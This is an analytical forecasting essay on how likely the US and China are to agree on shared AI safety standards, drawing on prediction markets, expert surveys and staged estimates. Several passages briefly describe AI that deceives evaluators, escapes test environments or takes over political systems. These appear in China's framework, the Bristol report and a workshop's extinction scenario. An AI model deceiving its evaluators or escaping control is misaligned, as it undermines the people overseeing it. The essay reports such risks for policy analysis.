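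Zhao's account also contains the best argument for a higher probability. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 names models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, and leading American executives have similar worries. If both governments fear the same behaviour, they could agree on a shared test for it even if they regulate companies differently. For example, they could agree on how to test whether a model escapes its test environment without agreeing on who may enter a laboratory.

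The incident channel could produce a harder case for the judge. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A published threshold would be specific, joint and identical for both countries. But it would classify incidents that had already happened, while the question is about standards for measuring a model's risks. No therefore seems the better answer.

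### How strict conditions lower a probability

A forecaster can estimate the chance that all the conditions will be met by multiplying the chance of meeting each one, given that the earlier ones have been met. Here is an invented example for the period to the end of 2027.

| Condition | Chance, given the conditions above it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The governments issue a joint or coordinated text on AI | 80% | 80% |
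| The text covers the testing of models | 50% | 40% |
| It names a specific test or method | 25% | 10% |
| Both countries adopt one identical version | 60% | 6% |
| An eligible official endorses it | 90% | about 5% |

The same person could therefore give a 40% chance to "a US–China text on testing AI models" and 5% to the Manifold question. Most of the difference comes from the requirement to name a test. Adding the Treasury to the list of offices would raise the 5% by less than one percentage point.

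If the two governments had already settled on one named test, relations would be good and an American cabinet member's endorsement would be close to automatic. The chance of an endorsement given that agreement is therefore much higher than the chance today, when it might seem unlikely that a cabinet member will endorse any technical document with China. Multiplying by today's chance would make the answer far too low.

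I invented my figures, so they can't confirm the automated estimate of 7%, but they show that someone could be quite optimistic about the talks and still give a probability near that. With about a year left and no named test under public discussion, a probability of roughly 5% seems reasonable.

### A moratorium before 2034

A second Manifold market, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, concerns a much stronger event. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) It resolves as Yes if, before 1 January 2034, governments announce a binding or enforced halt to training frontier AI beyond some threshold. Strict limits on computing power or capability also count if governments clearly intend them to prevent AGI. The price was 23% on 25 March 2026.

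The criteria require real enforcement, for example through chip controls, inspections or sanctions. Either all the major technological powers must adopt the halt, including at least the US, China, the EU and the UK, or a smaller coalition, such as the US and the EU, must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else with diplomatic pressure and credible threats to go further. Such a coalition would not need China's agreement and might threaten China. The criteria set no minimum length, so a short pause might count if governments enforced it.

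If all four powers adopted a halt, they would presumably need a common threshold, so that outcome comes close to including a shared standard. The coalition route would provide no evidence for or against US–China agreement, and we can't tell from the market price how likely each route is.

The 23% price for a moratorium implies a yearly hazard of about 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for the automated forecast on the shared test. At the forecast's rate, the chance of a shared test by the start of 2034 would be 28%. It is hard to believe that an enforced halt is almost as likely as a document that names a test. Interpolating the October 2025 Metaculus ladder also gives about 23% for the US and China being party before 2034 to any treaty that controls or monitors AI, which is a far weaker requirement than a moratorium. Either traders attribute much of the 23% to the coalition route or the price is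 too high.

There is good reason to doubt the price. Nine people had traded a total of about Ṁ3,300. That averages some Ṁ370 each, roughly a third of what Manifold gives a new user. Because Manifold uses play money, traders also risk no real money by betting on what they want to happen. The only comment under the market was "I hope so...", which suggests that the market attracts readers who hope for a yes, though it doesn't prove anything about the trades.

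The distant deadline causes a separate problem, which would exist even if traders used real money. A trader who is certain that no moratorium will come can buy No at 77 and collect 100 in January 2034, a return of 3.4% a year. Anyone who expects a higher return on shorter questions will not bet on this one, even if they think its price is wrong.

Suppose a trader thinks the chance is 10% and wants 5% a year for tying up the money for 7.8 years. The most they should pay for a Yes share is

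$$0.10 \times e^{-0.05 \times 7.8} \approx 0.07$$

and the most they should pay for a No share is 0.90 × 0.68, or about 0.61, which corresponds to a Yes price of 39%. At any price between 7% and 39%, this trader has no reason to buy either side and hold it to the end. They could still buy No in the hope of selling it earlier at a profit, but with nine traders that is a slow business. The effect leaves low-probability events overpriced more often than underpriced, because correcting them means locking up a lot of money for a small gain.

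Fear of AI could have the same effect, because someone who expects disaster without a moratorium would have little use for mana won by betting No.

### Markets with real money

A search of the real-money markets Polymarket and Kalshi and the forecasting company Good Judgment in early December 2026 found no live price on a shared US–China safety test or an international moratorium. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which ran a public forecasting platform, has closed and is now a read-only archive, according to a notice on its page *What percentage of U.S. AI publications will have a Chinese co-author* (2020).

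Its closest past question is *In the next six months, will U.S. and China announce the establishment* (2022), about a regular dialogue focused mainly on emerging technologies such as AI. Eighty forecasters put the probability at 1% on the day the question closed in June 2022. By then there was no time left for an announcement, so the figure is weak evidence of what they forecast in January.

Another Manifold market, *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?*, stood at 16% with 18 traders, but despite its title it has little to do with a safety standard. It resolves as Yes if Washington lifts its controls on advanced AI chips or if major American and Chinese organisations announce that they will build a frontier language model together.

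In May 2026, Polymarket ran a related question on whether the Trump administration would announce a US–China "AI safety channel" by 22 May. Any formal dialogue or communication mechanism on AI safety, risk or governance would count, a condition far easier to meet than agreement on a shared test. But the announcement had to be "definitive", so expressions of openness would not count.

Little money was traded at first. BetaPoly's *Trump-Xi Summit*, which displays Polymarket data, showed no trades on 12 May, the day after the market opened. On 13 May, Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* showed a 47% chance of Yes, based on $151 of trades. Earlier that day, Struct, a site that lists individual Polymarket trades, showed that seven traders had exchanged $72 and that the Yes price had fallen from 65 to 38 cents in about three hours. One of the seven bought Yes at 62 cents and soon afterwards bought No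 at 62 cents, paying $1.24 for a pair of shares that could return only $1. By comparison, Struct showed 681 traders and $173,000 of volume for a Polymarket question on a US–China tariff agreement by the end of May.

Traders put more money into Polymarket's market on the channel after the Beijing summit, and the price fell. On 14 May Bessent told CNBC that the two AI superpowers were "going to start talking", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Four days later the price implied an 8% chance, on $11,807 of trades. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue, but the White House had still not formally announced it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

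By 24 May the price was 100 cents, up almost 94 cents in a day, according to Orrery's *Trump-Xi Summit*. That implies the market settled Yes, although Orrery listed one disputed or pending settlement among the seven related markets and advised readers to check the outcome. The jump came around or after the deadline, when diplomacy could hardly have affected the result. The traders who had kept the price near 6 cents probably knew about the dialogue but doubted that remarks in interviews counted as a definitive announcement.

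## Expert surveys by the Council on Foreign Relations and the Forecasting Research Institute

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, so they can reach diplomats and officials who would not use Metaculus or Manifold, which are open to anyone. Two large surveys from the summer of 2026 covered related topics, but neither asked when states would agree on shared safety standards. Brandt and Segal ran one for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, and reported in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* what foreign policy experts expect AI governance to look like in 2035. The other, which appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system.

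### Governance in 2035

CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, 237 of them complete. Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. The capability scale ran from two or three actors able to build frontier systems to dozens. The governance scale ran from "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms" to each major country running its own competing framework. CFR reversed the governance scale for publication, so a high published score means common rules.

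More than 80% of respondents scored governance below 50, and 52% scored it below 30. The median was 29 and the mean 32.

Respondents disagreed much more about capability. About 46% expected it to stay concentrated and 54% expected it to spread, and only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60. How far capability spreads affects how many governments an agreement would need. If two or three actors can build frontier models, a US–China standard might cover nearly all of them, but if dozens can, it would leave most of them out.

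CFR combined the two scales into four possible worlds. The one closest to a US–China standard is "Regulated Bipolarity", in which capability is concentrated and governance is coherent. Fewer than 20% of respondents scored governance at 50 or above, and some of those expected capability to spread, so the share who foresaw Regulated Bipolarity must be even smaller.

### Why the survey gives no median date

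The score of 29 is a position on a scale, not a 29% chance of common rules by 2035. One respondent might give 30 because they are sure that governments will share a few weak rules, while another might see a 30% chance of full coherence and a 70% chance of none. Only the second has stated anything like a probability, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Treating 29 as a percentage and applying the constant-hazard formula would give a median date of about 2045, but the calculation would be meaningless. CFR also asked how confident people were in their estimates, on a five-point scale from "not confident" to "extremely confident", and Brandt and Segal describe the answers as humble. Those answers don't make the scores probabilities, and CFR asked only about 2035.

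A low score is also compatible with a shared safety test. A respondent who expected the US and China to adopt one test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but to set their own rules on everything else, could reasonably score governance at 20 or 30. The coherent end of the scale requires enforcement and the participation of all major countries, which is close to the treaty with verification at the top of the scale of events. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that these experts don't expect broad, enforced rules by 2035, but weak evidence about whether they expect one narrow test.

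CFR also asked respondents to rate how likely it was that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty would be in force with binding duties on frontier AI and verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". They answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Brandt and Segal don't discuss the result in their text, and it would be hard to use anyway, because "unlikely" might mean 10% to one person and 35% to another. The wording could also cover a treaty without the US or China, but it excludes a bilateral treaty between them.

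Respondents expected different governments and markets to adopt competing safety standards for frontier models, which is evidence against a common standard by 2035. CFR also asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged, and the most popular answer was a US–China bilateral agreement. That result shows which route experts consider most promising, but not how likely they think a framework is, since someone who gave it a 2% chance could still choose that answer.

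### Accidents and other turning points

CFR listed seven events and asked how each would shift respondents' estimates if it happened within the next three years. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought it would have minimal effect. The remaining respondents, up to a fifth, presumably expected an accident to make governance less coherent. Opinion on mass protests against AI was more divided, with 44% expecting more coherence and 35% little effect. A majority (53%) thought a US–China conflict would fragment governance.

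More than 70% also said that a binding international treaty would make governance more coherent, but this is nearly true by definition, since the scale measures common rules.

CFR asked respondents to rate the effect of each event separately, assuming it happened. It didn't ask which event was most likely to trigger change, but its list of takeaways said that more than 70% of respondents called a serious accident "the most likely trigger for change". A respondent could think an accident would bring governments together and still expect any agreement to come from an ordinary summit.

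The Forecasting Research Institute separately surveyed people on the chance of an accident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031.

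The headline date of 2035 is a conditional median. Multiplying the two expert figures gives roughly a 31% chance of a major harm event by 2035. This is approximate because the product of two medians may differ from the median of the products. If the condition means "by 2050", a straight line from 31% in 2035 to 62% in 2050 crosses 50% in about 2044, nine years after the headline date.

The same figures give about 16% by the end of 2031. At a constant rate, that is about 9% for the three years that CFR's respondents had in mind. So the institute's experts consider the event that most of those respondents thought would lead governments to cooperate unlikely in that period. But CFR's wording covers any serious accident or security incident "with international repercussions", even one with fewer than 50 deaths, so the chance of a qualifying event should be higher than 9%.

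CFR's respondents rated how far each event would shift their estimates on the governance scale, but a forecaster who wants to use the answers needs the effect as a change in probability. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a shared US–China test by 2035 is 8% without a major accident and 25% with one. With a 31% chance of the accident, the overall figure is

$$0.31 \times 25\% + 0.69 \times 8\% \approx 13\%$$

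An accident in 2034 would leave little time to negotiate, so even this probably overstates the contribution.

### Who answered the CFR survey

CFR invited its individual and corporate members and the Council of Councils, a network of foreign policy institutes that it runs. Among the respondents who gave personal details, 84% lived in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so at most about seven of them lived in China. The survey is therefore mostly evidence of what American foreign policy experts think, and they probably know much more about the obstacles in Washington than those in Beijing.

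The respondents were also old, with about 41% aged 65 or over and 1% under 35. About 73% rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, while 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology that highly. Expectations about capability differed clearly by age, with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expecting it to stay concentrated, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Giving the three main age groups equal weight would raise the overall share only from 46% to about 49%, so the sample's age doesn't explain the split. Brandt and Segal don't break down the governance answers by age.

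The timing of the answers may matter more. Some people answered before the Beijing summit of May 2026, after which China announced a new AI dialogue with the US, and others answered after it. All the answers came months before the two governments agreed on the incident channel in September.

### When a government will restrict a release

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that gives forecasts in regular rounds, or waves. The panel started in 2025 with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

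The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The institute's summary does not include a figure for the public on this question or the number of people who answered it.

If each deadline means the end of the year, the expert figures imply a yearly hazard of about 11% until the end of 2028, 20% for the next two years and 17% from 2031 to 2034. The Metaculus forecasts on signing a US–China AI treaty implied 4.2% a year for the early 2030s. Different people made those forecasts, but the lower rate for a treaty is unsurprising because it needs two governments to agree, while one government can restrict a release by itself.

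The years 2028, 2030 and 2034 are the quartiles of a typical expert's forecast, so they show that expert's uncertainty and not the spread between experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across the panel's early questions, disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty each accounted for about half of the total variation. If that also held in Wave 9, and if both were roughly bell-shaped, the middle half of all experts' combined forecasts would span about eight and a half years (6 × √2) instead of six.

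Forecasters who expected an early restriction saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had already become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also cited the powers that Article 93 of the EU's AI Act would give the European Commission from August 2026, which they considered the earliest plausible trigger. Those who expected a later date argued that government action is unnecessary when companies voluntarily withhold dangerous models. They added that governments usually regulate how people deploy and use a technology and seldom block its release.

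The first of these two groups sees Anthropic's decision as evidence that the danger has arrived, while the second sees it as evidence that companies will deal with the danger themselves. This disagreement matters for international standards because, if voluntary restraint is enough to keep governments from restricting releases at home, it will probably also weaken their interest in negotiating common limits abroad.

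### The American directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey wave closed, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not meet its criteria, because they require a government to restrict a system's release and the models had already been released. The institute said it would watch what happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and similar models.

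The ruling seems right on the wording. An identical order before release would have been harder to judge. Americans could still have used the models, so it is debatable whether the US government would have restricted their *public* release or only the foreign part of it. Export controls also usually serve national security, which a judge might not accept as "safety grounds". The directive did not resolve the question under its actual criteria, but someone who read the question loosely, as being about when a Western government would first limit access to a frontier model, would have thought this happened almost at once and concluded that the median of 2030 was badly wrong.

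Restrictions like this directive also make agreement between states harder. "Any foreign national" presumably includes the staff of foreign governments' testing bodies, unless Washington made exceptions. The British and American institutes had tested earlier models together, but they could not jointly test a model that only Americans may use. The same problem would be worse for an exchange of testing practice with China.

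### From one government's restriction to an agreement

A release restriction by the US, the UK or the EU would satisfy the Wave 9 question, even if no other government knew of it in advance. The government could use its own test, keep the test secret or use none. A Chinese restriction wouldn't count. Any one of the three listed governments is enough for a yes, whereas a US–China standard needs both governments to agree.

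Even so, the two events are probably connected. A government that has blocked a model has already had to decide what is too dangerous, and can bring that decision to a negotiation. It also has a reason to want foreign competitors held to the same limit. But a government that can protect itself through unilateral controls may see less need to negotiate.

Even a strong connection would make a restriction only modest evidence of a coming agreement, because experts already expect the restriction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the US and China adopt a shared test by the end of 2035. Suppose they also think that if this happens, it is 95% certain that one of the three governments will have restricted a release by then. Extending the Wave 9 forecast by a year at the same hazard gives a 79% chance of a restriction by the end of 2035. The chance of a shared test, given a restriction,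 is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.79} \approx 12\%$$

so the news would raise the forecast by only two percentage points. If 2035 ended with no restriction, the chance that a shared test existed would be 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.21, or about 2%. In this example, a long period without restrictions would tell the forecaster more than a restriction would. An early one, say in 2027, could still be more informative than these figures suggest, because the experts consider it much less likely.

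### When a share of votes became a probability

In its first report on the panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed that the institute had reported a predicted share of panelists' votes as the probability of an event. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description at the end of 2030.

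The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with invented numbers how far the two can differ. Take an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" comes out on top is then

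$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 36\%$$

although the expert's belief about AI itself is still 23%.

When experts predict a share of votes, their best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" in the fast world and 20% in the slow one, and the organisers penalise squared error, as LEAP does, an expert should answer with the probability-weighted average, again 36%. If the organisers penalised absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely world. Under squared-error scoring and the same assumptions, an expert who answered 23% would be giving rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

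Few respondents probably did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the three scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others gave a share of votes, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

The institute corrected the text, which now describes a share of panellists. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and that a panel vote at least gives researchers an outcome they can score. It added that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which titotal accepted. As a remedy, titotal proposed asking first for the plain probability and then, separately, for predictions about the panel that the institute can score later.

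Forecasts of international agreement can go wrong in the same way. Whether AI governance is "coherent" in 2035 will be as debatable as whether AI progress was rapid, and an organiser who settled it by a vote of experts would be collecting forecasts of expert opinion. The Wave 9 question on restrictions avoids this problem because a government order is on the public record, as a published text naming a shared test would be. But someone can still misdescribe the answers to a well-written question, as CFR did with its accident finding. Anyone who quotes a survey median should therefore check the question to see whether the number is a probability, a share of people or a score on a scale, and whether it assumes that something else has already happened.

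### The missing survey

A search in early December 2026 found no survey in which experts forecast the date of an international agreement on AI safety, so there is no median or spread to report.

Researchers have asked experts to date technical progress. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners, whose median year for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked LEAP for AGI dates, most recently in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On agreements, the survey of practitioners asked for opinions rather than dates. A majority wanted the US to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% were against and 17% were unsure. Some of the others doubted that anyone could enforce such agreements, or thought non-binding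 norms should come first. These answers can't substitute for a forecast, because a person can expect AGI in 2032 and want arms control but think that governments will never agree on any.

Two other projects covered related questions. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), selected Metaculus forecasters estimated whether particular confidence-building measures between the US and China could succeed. These measures are practical steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding over AI in nuclear command systems. In *The Global Expert Survey* (2026) by Genron NPO, a Japanese think tank, experts were asked whether AI could be brought into international governance, and 66.6% worried about unregulated competition and deeper division.

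| Survey | What it asked about agreement | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Segal | How coherent AI governance will be in 2035 | Score from 0 to 100 |
| CFR, treaty question | Whether a treaty with verification will be in force by 2035 | Five verbal options |
| Forecasting Research Institute, Wave 9 | When the US, UK or EU will restrict a release | Dates with probabilities |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Whether the US should pursue arms control for AI weapons | Opinion for or against |
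| Genron NPO | Whether international governance can include AI | Opinion |

Only Wave 9 has the right form, but it concerns a different event. The institute could fill the gap by asking its panel how likely the US and China are ever to publish a commitment to one named safety test for frontier models. It could also ask by which years the panellists would put the chance at 25%, 50% and 75%, assuming the commitment is eventually published. The LEAP experts include policy specialists, but an organiser would also need to recruit people who know how Beijing makes such decisions. The CFR survey had at most a handful of them.

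## Estimates built step by step: from risk awareness to a signed agreement

No survey has asked experts when states will agree on AI safety standards, but a forecaster can still build an estimate from smaller judgements. The forecaster splits the event into stages, estimates a probability or a duration for each, then multiplies the probabilities and adds the durations. In 2023 two authors applied this method to a US–China agreement on the training of AI models, the second building on the first. Many of their inputs are now out of date, but they wrote them down, so anyone can replace a number and see how the estimate changes.

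### What Guest thought an agreement would need

Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, called his hypothetical agreement CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). The US, China and perhaps other states would ban training runs likely to produce powerful misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. They would identify risky runs by rough signs, such as their size or the use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. On-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors would check compliance, and members would cooperate to keep AI chips out of non-member countries.

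This is close to the strongest event on the scale, a treaty in force with verification. However, Guest thought there was at least a 40% chance that such an agreement would begin as something less formal than a treaty. Two states that agreed on CHARTS would have a shared standard for frontier AI, but they could also adopt one without bans or inspections. A shared standard of some kind must therefore be at least as likely as CHARTS.

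Guest's main condition is a "risk awareness moment", the point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible. He gave a 90% chance that CHARTS requires such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about a 60% chance that it also requires one among the general public. One worried government might be enough, because it could offer the other government incentives to join. If American elites reached this point, he gave a 70% chance that Chinese elites would follow within a year.

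Even then, governments might not act. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a separate post on the idea, Guest points out that the measures may take too long to put in place, and that people who learn how dangerous advanced AI could be may also learn how much they stand to gain from it. Two governments that both want limits may each fear that the other will cheat. A risk awareness moment may also never come, for example if AI advances so quickly that the public has no time to change its mind.

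### From awareness to signature

For his central estimate, Guest assumed that elites and the public in both countries had already had their risk awareness moments. He also assumed that people worried about AI's long-term risks were pushing hard for CHARTS, with the equivalent of at least ten of them working on it full time. He then multiplied two probabilities:

$$0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.42$$

The 60% is the chance that the US and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China. After a risk awareness moment they would accept that the danger was real, but they might doubt that China would keep its word, or resent the inspections and the loss of useful training runs. The 70% is the chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. By then the US would have accepted a deal in principle, so the main remaining risk was that the two sides couldn't agree on details such as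 verification. Guest rounded the result to 40%.

He defined "serious" negotiations as ones in which all parties want an agreement enough to eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe comes first. Talks that last ten years and then collapse for lack of will were therefore never serious. This makes the forecast hard to check, because an observer can't tell whether talks are serious until they succeed or fail.

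Guest estimated that getting from the risk awareness moment to a signature would take about four years, with a range of two to eight. He started from how long earlier agreements took to reach, which averaged 4.5 years with his weights, and shortened that mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. But he noted that AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and that leaders might delay to learn which measures work best. He gave a 70% chance that, within six months of the signing, CHARTS would be in force or states would mostly be following it informally.

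He acknowledged that he had found no data on how often states conclude proposed agreements and had based both probabilities on his own reflection. By default, his ranges show where he thought his best guess might end up after more research, not where the true value would probably fall. For the negotiating time, however, he mentions a probability distribution over durations, so he may have meant that range as something closer to an ordinary forecast.

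### The Bristol estimate of the time available

Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough. Later in 2023, a Bristol AI Safety Centre report, *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, took up that question. It uses Guest's definition of a risk awareness moment but applies it only to policy elites, because researchers disagree about how much public opinion influences American policy and there is little polling on what the Chinese public thinks about AI risk.

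The report gives a 44% chance that American elites were already having their risk awareness moment in 2023. For Chinese elites, it gives 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. As evidence for the US, it notes that well-known AI scientists and company heads had warned of catastrophe and that members of Congress had begun to voice concern, though few of them wanted extreme precautions. A diplomat and a government adviser from China had raised the risks at the UN, but the country lagged behind in AI and had reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its chip factories. In an alternative scenario where the moment was still two or three years away, the report gives a 60% chance that it would come by 2026.

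The report uses Guest's figure of four years for the negotiation, although its author would have guessed one or two. It then adds six to twelve months for setting up an inspection body and starting to enforce the rules.

The report describes three ways an agreement could come too late to be useful, and estimates how likely each is. AI might become so efficient that controls on chips no longer held it back (20–40%). Misaligned AI might take over political systems within a year of the arrival of transformative AI (over 80%). Or the economy might come to depend on AI too heavily for governments to restrict it, perhaps two years before transformative AI (60–80%). "Transformative" here means able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. The report takes its dates for transformative AI from a literature review, which put the chance of its arrival at 10% by 2025, 50% by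 2045 and 90% some time after 2070.

The Bristol estimate is that there is at least a 40% chance that alarmed governments would have enough time to negotiate seriously, whereas Guest's 40% is the chance that they would negotiate seriously at all.

### Reproducing the Bristol figure

The Bristol report doesn't show the calculation that leads to 40%, but a simple version comes close. Suppose there is a 60% chance that elites are sufficiently worried by the end of 2026. Four years of negotiation lead to the end of 2030, and nine months of setting up lead to autumn 2031. If CHARTS stops being useful two years before transformative AI, that AI must arrive after autumn 2033. The chance of its arrival rises by 40 percentage points between the end of 2025 and the end of 2045, or two points a year on a straight line, so it reaches 25.5% by autumn 2033. The chance of adequate time is then

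$$0.60 \times (1 - 0.255) \approx 45\%$$

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Original value | New value | Chance of adequate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as above | | | 45% |
| Awareness by end of 2026 | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| Awareness by end of 2026 | 60% | 72% | 54% |
| Negotiation | 4 years | 2 years | 47% |
| Negotiation | 4 years | 8 years | 40% |
| Setting up verification | 9 months | 3 years | 42% |
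| CHARTS stops being useful | 2 years before transformative AI | 1 year after | 48% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2045 | 2033 | 31% |

(The 48% and 72% are the ends of the report's own range for awareness.)

The length of the negotiation, which Guest researched most carefully, hardly affects the result. Each extra year of talks lowers the estimate by about one percentage point if the median date for transformative AI is 2045, but by about three if it is 2033.

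The simple version is probably too low. The 60% may apply only if the moment had not already come in 2023. If so, the chance of awareness among American elites by 2026 would be 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.60, or 78%, and the chance of adequate time would be about 60%. The simple version also ignores elites who first become alarmed after 2026, when there might still be time. Both points are consistent with the report's estimate of "at least" 40%.

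Even with enough time, states may not reach an agreement. Multiplying the 45% by Guest's 0.42 gives about a 19% chance of a working agreement in time. Guest's figure also assumes an alarmed public and an energetic campaign.

Leaving transformative AI aside, the same inputs give a rough forecast of when CHARTS would be signed. If the moment comes at the end of 2026 or never, the chance of a signature is 0.60 × 0.42, or about 25%. Four years is the middle of Guest's range, so about half of that probability, 13%, falls before the end of 2030, and nearly all of it before the end of 2034. A forecaster who accepted all these numbers would have a median signing date of late 2030 if CHARTS is signed at all, but no unconditional median, because the total chance of a signature is below 50%.

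### Scenarios for 2030

The 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute started from complete scenarios instead of stages. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differ in how fast AI advances and how much companies and countries cooperate (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*).

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Cooperation |
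|---|---|---|
| The Pause Perdures | Nothing much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023 | Laws, norms and institutions hold AI at that level |
| Gatekeeper | One system that is arguably superintelligent | An international non-profit runs it, and a global agreement prevents rivals |
| Accelerando, Diminuendo | Many powerful systems, to which people have handed over most decisions | Companies compete, and the human population is falling |
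| Crash on Takeoff | AI that improved itself until humans lost control | A company secretly takes the decisive step, and humanity is extinct |

Aldred reports participants' forecasts of developments that would push the world towards one scenario or another, but gives no probabilities for the scenarios themselves. Besides the 16% chance of a US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030, participants gave an 8.5% chance that the American president would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025, and a 5% chance that the Chinese president would. They also doubted that governments would introduce the domestic measures an agreement might rely on. They gave a 15% chance that governments would limit computing capacity by 2027, 15% that they would require reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7% that by 2028 they would enforce firmware updates that track how chips are used.

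The participants gave an 80% chance by 2030 of a "moderate AI catastrophe", which required only a disaster that led a senior member of government in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The estimate therefore doesn't show that they thought a risk awareness moment was nearly certain. For the much more strictly defined event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' answers implied roughly a 31% chance by 2035.

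One group's story of how the world might reach the Pause scenario resembles Guest's stages. In 2026 terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and media coverage makes governments favour a pause. The US leads negotiations on a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. China at first resists the treaty, but joins because its access to AI chips depends on doing so.

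### Inputs that events have overtaken

In the workshop's story, China is at least five years behind and has not trained a model as good as GPT-4. Chinese companies have since released models well beyond that level, so the US could not count on that much leverage. The Bristol report also counted China's lag as a reason for Chinese elites to care more about catching up than about risk. The Pause scenario now looks nearly impossible, because both countries have models much more capable than GPT-4 and would have to withdraw them.

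The forecast on compulsory reporting went out of date within months. The participants had thought such a measure unlikely, but in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any negotiation could use the measure.

It is harder to say whether the risk awareness moment has come. In June 2026 Washington suspended foreigners' access to two frontier models, and after a year of AI incidents it agreed with Beijing on an incident channel. Governments wouldn't have done either in 2023, but both measures are mild compared with CHARTS. At Shenzhen in November, Trump was still rejecting global AI regulation. Concern has clearly risen, though probably not as far as Guest had in mind. The concept has no resolution criteria, so observers could disagree indefinitely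 about whether the moment has come.

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions the first stage because people who no longer trust the same sources may dismiss a warning or fit it into what they already believe. The incidents of 2026 also give this doubt some support. In Guest's model, enough of the right people must draw the same conclusion from an accident, and a serious accident doesn't guarantee that they will.

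The review gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025. It didn't, and removing that 10% raises the chance of an arrival after autumn 2033 from 74.5% to 83%. But some newer forecasts of related events are much earlier. American national security practitioners, for example, gave a median of 2032 for AGI-like systems, though these might not transform the economy at once. If transformative AI had the same median, a risk awareness moment in December 2026 would leave less than an even chance of adequate time, even with no further delays.

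Setting up verification could also take longer than the six to twelve months in the Bristol report. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to install special hardware in data centres and build a facility, trusted by both sides, that could check computations without revealing private data. Governments could do some of this while they negotiate, as Guest assumed, but only if they started early.

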